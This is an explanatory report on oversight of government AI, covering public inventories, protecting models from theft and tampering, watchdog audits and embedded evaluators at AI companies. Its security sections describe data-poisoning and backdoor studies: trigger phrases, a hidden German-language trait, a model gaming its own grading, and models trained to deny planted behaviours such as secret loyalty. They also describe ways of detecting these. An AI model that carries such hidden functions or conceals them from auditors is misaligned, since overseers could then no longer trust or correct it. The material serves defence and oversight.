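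Two reviews of the DHS inventory in 2026 reached different conclusions because they applied different tests. In February, GAO checked the content of the filing and found that it contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, asked whether the public could use the inventory to judge the risks of particular systems, and argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards. For example, ICE filled in the field about monitoring Mobile Fortify with a one-line answer that doesn't help anyone judge the system's risks.

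### How much can a government safely publish?

The main argument for secrecy is that disclosure helps people avoid detection. If an army revealed that its software flags groups of vehicles travelling close together, enemy drivers would spread out. If a benefits office published the signs of fraud its model uses, dishonest claimants could avoid them, while honest ones, who had no reason to study the list, might still trigger them. FedScoop notes that job applicants adapt in this way, rewriting their CVs to suit the tools that screen them. An adversary might also combine many individually harmless register entries to work out what an agency can and cannot do, or use the names of suppliers to choose whom to hack.

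These dangers come mostly from operating details, such as the data a model uses, its thresholds and the places where it runs. A government can usually publish a system's existence, purpose and legal basis without revealing those details. The entry for the border towers names the manufacturer and the kinds of object the system detects, but a smuggler would also want to know where the towers are and what they fail to detect. DHS has published entries for several of its most controversial enforcement tools, including Mobile Fortify and ELITE, and still uses them. This makes it harder to argue that every such tool must stay secret, though it does not prove that publication was harmless.

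Some systems cannot be listed in a public register because even their purpose is sensitive. Skynet, for example, reportedly compared people's phone records with those of terrorist couriers, and a courier who learned of this could have left the phone at home. Governments can instead disclose such a system to overseers with security clearance, such as a legislative committee or, in the EU, the regulators who can read the closed section of the EU database. The system is then declared but not public, so the people it selects still cannot challenge it themselves and depend on the overseers to ask the right questions.

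If the operator alone decides that a system is too sensitive to list, it can use the exemption to avoid embarrassment as well as danger. In 2023 Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, urged OMB not to exempt such systems broadly. He warned that inventories "are only as valuable as compliance with them is", according to EPIC's *Homeland Security adds facial comparison, machine learning uses to AI inventory* (2023). A narrower rule could require agencies to give a written reason for each omission, submit it to an outside body for review, and publish the number of systems withheld. An adversary would learn very little from that number, but a committee could compare it with the number of systems the agency had shown its members.

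### What a missing entry can mean

Some omissions are honest mistakes. Brookings says that some offices do not know what to report or in how much detail. An agency may not know it has bought AI. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) notes that suppliers may build AI into products and that the FBI usually lacks the technical information to check.

Some gaps in public AI inventories result from timing. The FBI's chief AI officer said in August 2026 that the bureau had 139 approved uses, while its January inventory listed 50. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the additional approvals would appear in the next annual edition (*FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed*, 2026). Some of the unlisted uses may have been approved but not yet started. But a person investigated with one of the new tools that summer could not have learned about the tool from the inventory.

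A system may be missing from a public register because of a mistake, a delay, a valid exemption or deliberate concealment, and a reader of the register cannot tell which. Auditors from the DHS inspector general's office compared the department's public list with its internal one and found 66 uses that DHS had left out of its public reporting without formal justification. This comparison would not have found a system that staff had kept off both lists.

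## Protecting systems from theft and tampering

A safety test or a register entry describes a system as it was on one day. If an outsider later alters the system, its operator may keep trusting it, and a stolen copy runs under none of the operator's rules. Good security reduces both dangers, but it can also hinder oversight, because inspectors usually can't get into a network that is secured against spies.

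### Six points of attack

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a targeting system that turns several kinds of intelligence into a ranked list of sites. An attacker could interfere with it at six points.

| Point of attack | Harm to a decision | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns a wrong pattern, or a function that stays dormant until a trigger appears | Trace and screen the data, then test the trained model |
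| Model weights | A thief runs the model without controls, or an intruder changes what it recommends | Allow very few people and machines near the weights, and run only signed versions |
| Live inputs | A false report puts a civilian site on the list | Require agreement between independent sources |
| Connection to the user | The officer sees an altered list, or none | Encrypt the traffic and verify both ends |
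| Logs | Investigators cannot establish what the officer saw | Keep a record that neither the system nor its staff can rewrite |
| Supervisors | Someone approves a bad recommendation under threat, for money or with a stolen login | Require two people for critical steps, and give staff a safe way to report pressure |

Suppose a faked radio message suggests that a school contains a command post. If the software raises the site's score on that message alone, the officer sees a high-confidence recommendation. A rule that also requires a recent image would force the adversary to fake two unrelated sources. The same rule would catch some honest mistakes, such as the old database record behind the Minab strike.

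A broken connection to a decision-support system does not launch anything by itself, but officers in a hurry may use an old list. They need a rule for how long a list stays valid.

### How little poisoned data it takes

Poisoning means adding manipulated examples to a model's training data. Attackers often do this to create a backdoor, a hidden function that a particular trigger switches on. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

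In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, each designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

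The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share during fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a finished model. The researchers taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. An agency that adapts a bought model to its own records is also fine-tuning it. The agency can check where a few thousand records came from, which gives it an advantage over the original developer, since nobody can check the whole public web.

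Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and is easy to notice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result makes data poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex policy in a frontier model. A function that quietly lowers estimates of civilian harm might need many more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally add, and they found that further training on clean text weakened one of the backdoors.

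### Why screening one batch of data can fail

A careful buyer might train a small test model on a suspicious batch of data to see whether the model misbehaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a batch can pass this check and still plant a backdoor once it is combined with the rest of the data.

In their main experiment, the researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that were written without the German instruction, in response to requests that did not mention Michael. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

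They found a weaker version of the effect with harmful behaviour. In the poisoned examples, a model instructed to care only about passing gamed its own grading. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate under that instruction rose to 15.7%, but the rate under a normal instruction stayed close to that of a model without this training.

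Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned batch, the task of listing numbers and the name Michael always occur together, so training mostly links German to the task. The clean lists show that the task does not go with German, which leaves the name. Their simplified model of this is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

where L is the share of the hidden trait that appears when the trigger does, p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data. It rises to 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples,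 but stays at 3% if those examples are unrelated. The formula does not explain everything they saw, since one model learned the trait from poisoned data alone once there was enough of it.

Most of these experiments used two small language models and poisoned data that the researchers made themselves. They are still a good reason to test suspicious data as part of the full training mixture. Clarke and colleagues also propose removing features that mark where data came from, such as a template that only one source uses, but they have not tested this.

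### Finding a hidden function

Ordinary tests measure how a model behaves on typical cases, where a backdoor has no effect. If a trigger occurs in one case in a million, a test with 10,000 random cases has about a 1% chance of including it. If it did, the tester would see one wrong answer and probably mistake it for an ordinary error.

The trigger can also look ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model whose behaviour changes with the current year. An army could test such a model throughout 2026 and find nothing wrong, unless someone changed the date given to the model.

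Some newer methods look inside the model instead of waiting for the trigger to come up. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that does not need to know the trigger in advance. It exploits three weaknesses of backdoors. Poisoned models tend to repeat fragments of the data that poisoned them, they process a trigger almost separately from the rest of a request, and they often respond to part of a trigger as well as the whole. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can only access a model over the internet cannot use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so it would be better at detecting a backdoor that outputs a fixed phrase than one that slightly biases a ranking.

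*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares a suspect model with one assumed to be clean. The researchers train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on harmless requests, then look for requests on which the two still differ. In one test, the suspect quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of requests by suspicion. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the method's top ten scored 0.74, against 0.01 for a random order. On another backdoor, triggered by a fixed phrase, the method scored 0.34. Requests close to the trigger also stood out, which gives an investigator a lead.

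Hidden behaviour is harder to find when a model has learned to deny it. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator examined 56 models with planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and made ten guesses about each. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool. Most of that gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gain largely disappeared on models that had learned it from example conversations and then had the toughest training against confessing. The investigator was a small model from 2025, so current ones may do better. But unlike some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, a function with a rare trigger would not appear in ordinary conversation, so it may be harder to find.

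A buyer who gets a positive result from any of these methods has a strong reason to reject the model or investigate further, but a negative result is much weaker evidence, particularly for a large model or a subtle function.

### RAND's five security levels

Securing the training data does little good if someone can later steal the finished model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and found that attackers had already used most of them. It proposed five levels of protection, each including all the measures from the levels below it.

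| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, approval by more than one person |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, logs protected by hardware |
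| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, supervised access for everyone |

Limits on outgoing data are useful because large models take up terabytes. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out only one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about five and a half years to send it all. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits would barely affect legitimate work, while others expected severe harm to it and little benefit. The experts also disagreed about whether a laboratory had to cut the number of people with access down to the low tens.

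RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The levels are non-binding guidance. Many organisations already had some of the lower-level measures. But the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that laboratories still sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would fall short of level 2.

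The clearest sign of progress since then is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn level 5 into detailed requirements, aiming to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. They want weights to stay in small enclaves inside a network with no outside connection, and staff to screen all incoming data for poisoning. They acknowledge that current screening would not stop a sophisticated adversary and that commercial AI chips still lack some of the protection the draft calls for. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed, but the draft includes a disclaimer that contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

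Government adoption is harder to see. People from government helped with the draft, and the Pentagon already runs some models on classified networks. But in 2026 Rosen and Anderson-Samways were still urging the Pentagon to pilot a secure data centre for running and fine-tuning decision-support models.

Protecting a model's weights also does not protect what researchers know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five security levels to the methods behind a model and lists 44 ways to steal them. A researcher could explain some of the methods in a short conversation, so a limit on outgoing data would not protect them.

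### Theft and distillation

Stealing a model's weights saves a thief most of the cost of building the model. RAND cited an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $78 million, and put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

None of the guardrails described so far apply to a stolen copy. The supplier cannot monitor or recall it, just as with a model whose weights are public, and it will not appear in any public register. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

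Distillation can have a similar result to stealing a model, without a break-in. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The new model is not an exact copy and may be weaker, but whoever trained it holds the weights and can use, sell or publish them without the original supplier's limits.

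American developers, including OpenAI, have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models. Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

For controlling decision support, the dispute over terms matters less than how a distilled model can be used. If the model can sort intelligence reports well enough, an army can use it for purposes that the original supplier forbids.

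Guarding a model's weights does not prevent distillation, because another developer can train a model on its answers. RAND's level 3 includes limits on requests from one account and checks for suspicious patterns, but most of RAND's experts were very unsure how feasible distillation was as an attack. A military model on a closed network with vetted users is much less exposed than a public chatbot.

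Distillation is also risky for those who use it. Clarke and colleagues warn that when a model learns from several specialised ones, an unwanted trait in one of them could act as poisoned data, and the output of the others could act as clean data that strengthens the trait. An army could then rely on a model with a hidden function that nobody had planted.

### Attacks on the people who supervise

Attackers can target the human oversight of an AI system as well as the system itself. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, bases its analysis on four things a supervisor needs: an understanding of the system, the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Attackers can undermine a supervisor's understanding by tampering with the model, and can remove the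 power to intervene by flooding the network with traffic. They can also use threats to take away a supervisor's control over their own actions, or bribes to change their intentions.

A stolen login is especially damaging because the records then show the intruder's approvals as the supervisor's. Ditz and colleagues recommend intrusion detection, encryption, training against manipulation, and secure channels for staff to report threats. Their analysis is conceptual, so it does not show how common these attacks are or how well the defences work.

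If an AI system can write to its own log files, someone who gains control of it could hide forbidden operations, and so could a bribed supervisor with the same access. A safer design lets the system and its supervisors add log entries but not change or delete them.

### Keeping intruders out without shutting out overseers

Measures that protect a system from spies can also shield its operator from scrutiny. Restricting access leaves fewer people who might notice an abuse and report it. Under the draft level 5 standard, staff with the most sensitive access would accept close monitoring and restrictions that continue after they leave. The company's own security officer would certify its buildings. None of these rules gives an outside watchdog access, though they make sense as defenses against a foreign intelligence service.

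One solution is for a legislature or regulator to have a few inspectors vetted to the same standard as the operator's staff. These inspectors could examine the system on site without taking any data away. The operator should not be able to veto individual inspectors, or it could use the vetting to keep out the most persistent ones.

Tamper-evident logs can help investigators detect altered records without anyone entering the building. Software gives each log entry a short code, called a hash, calculated from the entry and the previous hash. If someone later changes an entry, its hash and every hash after it change too. Each night the operator sends the latest hash to a second body, such as an inspector general. A secret agency can do this safely because nobody can read the targets from a hash. After a disputed strike, investigators recalculate the hashes from the operator's log, and a mismatch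 with the hash held by the second body shows that somebody has altered the record.

A hash can show that a record has changed but cannot restore the original, so the second body could also hold an encrypted copy of the whole log. The key would be split between that body and a judge, because an operator that held part of it could block an inquiry. The archive would attract spies, so an agency might limit it to the records that matter most, such as what each officer saw before approving a target.

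Neither method shows that an entry was true when the system wrote it. Hardware can help with this. The draft standard calls for chips that can prove their identity and run only approved code. This is meant to keep intruders out, but a watchdog could use the same feature to confirm that the model in use is the version it tested. The chips and the log provide evidence only about the machines connected to them. If a unit runs a copied model on a separate computer, the official log won't record it, even if the log is complete and unaltered.

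## How watchdogs monitor systems they know about

Once an operator has declared a system, a watchdog can check whether the operator uses it as approved. How much the watchdog can learn depends mainly on its access, which ranges from complete logs to a few contract notices.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a police force has declared software that ranks streets for burglary patrols. An auditor starts with the approved purpose, which has to be specific enough to rule some uses out. If the purpose is "ranking streets for burglary patrols, using the past year's crime reports", an officer who uses the software to look up people who attended a protest has breached it. A purpose as vague as "supporting community safety" would allow almost any use.

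The auditor then obtains contracts and test reports, which show what the force intended, and logs, which show what its officers did. The auditor has to choose which log entries to read, because if the force chose, it could leave out the bad ones. If 1,000 of 50,000 searches broke the rules, a random sample of 200 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If only 20 did, the chance would be about 8%, and the auditor would do better to look for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one address.

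Next, the auditor tests the version that officers are using. The auditor can, for example, enter pairs of cases that differ in a single fact, such as the share of immigrants in a neighbourhood, and see whether the ranking changes. The auditor also compares the software's recommendations with what happened afterwards. The comparison must include some low-ranked streets, because records of successful patrols don't cover burglaries in places that no patrol visited.

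Private interviews can reveal habits that the logs don't record. For example, sergeants might treat the ranking as an order even though the force's policy describes it as advice. The auditor then reports what they found and what they could not check. If the auditor or another body has the authority, it requires changes, sets a deadline and checks again.

| Step | What it needs | What is possible with partial access |
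|---|---|---|
| Establish the approved purpose | The written approval and its conditions | Compare public statements, contracts and register entries |
| Obtain documents and logs | A right to copy records and choose the sample | Ask the operator to run set queries and return totals |
| Test the system | The version in use and realistic data | Have the operator run the auditor's test cases |
| Compare outputs with outcomes | Linked records, including cases the system passed over | Compare totals for different groups |
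| Interview users | Private conversations and protection from retaliation | Talk to former staff and people the system affected |
| Report | Freedom to publish, or a body with clearance to report to | Publish the conclusions and say what evidence is missing |
| Require changes | Power to suspend the system or fine the operator | Make recommendations, seek publicity or go to court |

An outside review can lead to changes even when the reviewer cannot order them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and expected the company to revise the public version along the lines METR's updated review described.

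### Why four audits may be worth less than they seem

If a breach keeps recurring and each audit independently has a 30% chance of catching it, the chance that four audits all miss it is 0.7^4, or about 24%. The chance that at least one catches it is about 76%.

Audits are independent if missing a breach in one does not make missing it in the next more likely. Real audits are often not independent. The same team may return with the same checklist and read the same log, which does not record the breach. The operator may also learn what the auditors check and move the misuse elsewhere.

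Suppose half of all breaches leave traces in the log, and each audit has a 60% chance of catching those. The other half leave no traces, so audits never catch them. The average chance per audit is still 30%, but four audits now catch a breach only about 49% of the time, and more audits could never raise that above 50%. A watchdog would gain more by changing its methods, for instance by interviewing users one year and making an unannounced visit the next. Audits can also build on one another if a team follows up on something odd that an earlier team noticed.

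### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives an unusually complete account of an outside audit. In early 2023, Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, asked the city for the code and documents behind a model it was developing to screen welfare applications. In other investigations Lighthouse had fought for more than a year to get such material, but Amsterdam handed it over immediately. Data-protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on the real data and sent back totals for each group.

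The model scored applications on 15 pieces of information, none of which directly stated an applicant's gender or racial background. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city had trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of benefit recipients.

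The totals for the city's first model show how much a finding of bias can depend on the measure:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 177 | 137 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33% | 40% |
| Share of sound applications that the model flagged | 44% | 26% |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model was much more likely to flag non-Dutch people than Dutch people, but its flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. Both can be true because about 60% of non-Dutch applications in the data were labelled as worth investigating, against 47% of Dutch ones. When those rates differ, no imperfect model can equalise all the error measures across the two groups at once. The labels may also have been biased, since they came from caseworkers' judgements.

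Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would fall evenly across groups. The first model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with Western nationality. After the city gave different weights to the training cases, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

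From June to August 2023, the city used the adjusted model on all new applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased but were barely more likely than before to find a real problem. Lighthouse thinks the threshold for a flag was probably too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal of the bias. The city announced in late November that it would shelve the pilot.

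According to its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than a staff member. Earlier tests gave the city some reason to believe this. The city discovered the failure only when it compared the model's flags with what investigators found in real use.

The city ran the tests, so it could have supplied false figures. Lighthouse saw no sign of this, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Amsterdam also stopped the pilot before Lighthouse published its analysis, so Lighthouse explained a failure that the city had already found.

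Rotterdam was less forthcoming about its own model. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that the model used 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills, to rank the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and that the city referred the top tenth for investigation. Rotterdam told Lighthouse it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the reporters got some key information only because officials sent it by accident.

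Once they had the model, the journalists could test different profiles. van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) write that a non-Dutch mother with money problems was among the highest-risk profiles, and that being young and speaking little Dutch raised the score further. Here too, the authorities had acted before the journalists published. The Pulitzer Center reports that Rotterdam suspended the system in 2021 after a critical external review that the Dutch government had commissioned.

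### Which watchdogs can order changes

Journalists could publish what they found in Amsterdam and Rotterdam, but could not order either city to do anything. Other watchdogs have more legal power, often over a narrower range of systems.

| Watchdog | Legal power | Access | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authorities | Can order an operator to stop using personal data, and often fine it | Can demand records and enter premises, but national security is usually excluded | Strong in law, less so in engineering | Protected by law, though governments set budgets |
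| National auditors | Mostly recommend | Wide access to government records, less to intelligence agencies | Strong on records and spending | Usually report to the legislature |
| Intelligence oversight bodies | Some approve surveillance warrants, others only advise | Classified records | Often more legal than technical | Depends on who appoints members and can withhold material |
| European Commission's AI Office | Can demand information, and the Commission can fine suppliers or restrict their models | General-purpose models, but not how a ministry uses them | Technical staff | Part of the Commission |
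| Independent evaluators | None | Whatever the company agrees to | Strong on AI models | Depend on companies for access, and sometimes for fees |
| Campaign groups | Can complain, sue and testify | Public records and leaks | Varies | Free of the operator, but have their own causes |
| Journalists | Can publish and request records | Public records, sources and leaks | Varies | Usually free of the operator |

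Data protection authorities have the strongest powers over civilian operators, but may use them late. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data when handling childcare benefits, after the government had resigned over the benefits scandal.

National auditors can compare an agency's conduct with every rule that applies to it. GAO (2025) counted 94 AI requirements that applied to or affected the whole US government. It also counted ten executive-branch oversight and advisory groups with a role in implementing those requirements or overseeing AI. With so many groups involved, each may assume that another is checking a particular system.

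The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. It can evaluate a model and fine its supplier up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could help if a benefits office's software relies on a faulty commercial model, but national regulators are responsible for cases where an official misuses a sound one.

Campaign groups can also try to change the rules. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told a House subcommittee in June that governments must not adopt powerful AI without clear safeguards (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*).

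### Looking into British intelligence from outside

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, can require the intelligence agencies to provide documents and access to their systems. The commissioner's office has a panel of technical advisers. A committee of Parliament examines the agencies' policies and operations, though ministers can withhold some material from it. Most of what these overseers see stays secret, so outsiders have to work from much weaker evidence.

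*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the London campaign group Privacy International on 3 November 2026, shows what outsiders can learn from leaked documents, cryptic procurement requests and public statements. The researchers concluded that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of huge amounts of public and private data, and that the software can probably map relationships, predict movements and identify intelligence targets.

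Some of the evidence concerns money and equipment. In 2025, the British government gave its National Security Strategic Investment Fund an extra £330 million over four years for technologies that may include AI. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that Amazon would host data for the intelligence agencies. Former heads of the CIA and MI6 have also described using AI to summarise information and find important details in large datasets.

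This is good evidence that the agencies have the means and the desire to use AI. It doesn't establish which system influenced which decision, or how often a system was wrong. Privacy International acknowledges that it had to piece its account together, and uses words such as "appear" and "likely". Its conclusion that British agencies use AI with "few guardrails or consequences" is harder to assess. It points out that the government exempts the agencies from many rules, but an exempt agency may still apply internal checks, and the agencies still need warrants for their most intrusive surveillance.

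The commissioner's inspectors could test that conclusion by comparing each decision in a sample of AI-assisted decisions with its warrant and its result. They could publish the error rates without naming targets. Until someone does this, the public has to rely on either a campaign group with little access or official assurances that the public can't check.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

A watchdog that audits an agency often can't see how the supplier trained the model inside the agency's software. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work on their premises and see some of how they train their models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some dangers arise during development and depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Evaluators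 have found weaknesses in the systems AI companies use to monitor their own agents.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun to give METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff use company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

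METR's first large study under this arrangement examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work lasted eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, and that METR took no payment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers. METR could describe what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers know where they have to trust its judgement.

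METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, left out much less. It states that, except where noted, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. The October study dealt with a more commercially sensitive subject, which may explain the difference. The difference also suggests that evaluators with deeper access may be able to publish a smaller share of what they learn.

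OpenAI's arrangements are more restricted. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve the staff, decides on requests for further access and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

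Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

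NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that this falls far short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners, but agrees that it does not meet Altman's promise.

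The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, has close social ties to the industry, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged the ties, and an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR had not intended to claim it was providing meaningful oversight. METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public, though it can't make the company act on its views. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

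A further problem arises when a company pays its evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helped build Rotterdam's welfare model. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

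Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers. A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the draft had one Republican backer. Two rival bills would also set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

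A government evaluator at OpenAI or Anthropic would mainly see how the company builds and tests its models. If a model runs on a classified network where the supplier can't read the prompts, the evaluator can't read them either. Someone therefore also has to audit the army or agency that uses the model.

### When a supplier equips the overseer

The people who audit secret systems often lack money and technical staff, and AI suppliers have offered to help. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promises government oversight bodies in democracies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products over the following year. It also plans to pilot tools that help reviewers examine the records of AI-assisted decisions, including the system's inputs and outputs.

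OpenAI argues that small teams with "paper-era methods" can't review systems that work at machine speed. That is true of Maven, which can handle 5,000 targets a day. Software could pick out the cases that officers approved in a few seconds, so a small team could focus on those. A supplier also knows its own product, and may be able to train overseers sooner than a legislature could hire experts.

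The company says it should not be the one overseeing the government. The participating bodies would keep control of the evidence and findings, and the tools would work with other companies' models "where feasible".

OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it also sells to the agencies under review, and a critical report from an overseer could lose it a contract. BABL AI's *OpenAI Launches Government Initiative to Support AI Use in Public Sector* (2025) describes a pilot with the US Defense Department, and OpenAI has since agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the US Army, to advise on national security modernisation.

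This could matter even if OpenAI never interfered with an inquiry. Its trainers might focus on the risks the company considers important. An oversight body that builds its work around free credits may have to pay or lose the tool when they run out. If the same model helps an officer choose a target and later helps an inspector review the choice, it may overlook the same missing evidence both times.

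An overseer could accept the training and still protect itself by reviewing decisions with a different company's model, having staff read a random sample by hand, and testing the tool on planted breaches. Suppliers could also pay into a common fund that oversight bodies spend as they choose, much like the pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer for evaluators. Suppliers would lose some influence over which tools the overseers use, but the fund would still address the shortage of money and skills that OpenAI describes.

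## Why covert systems are harder to detect

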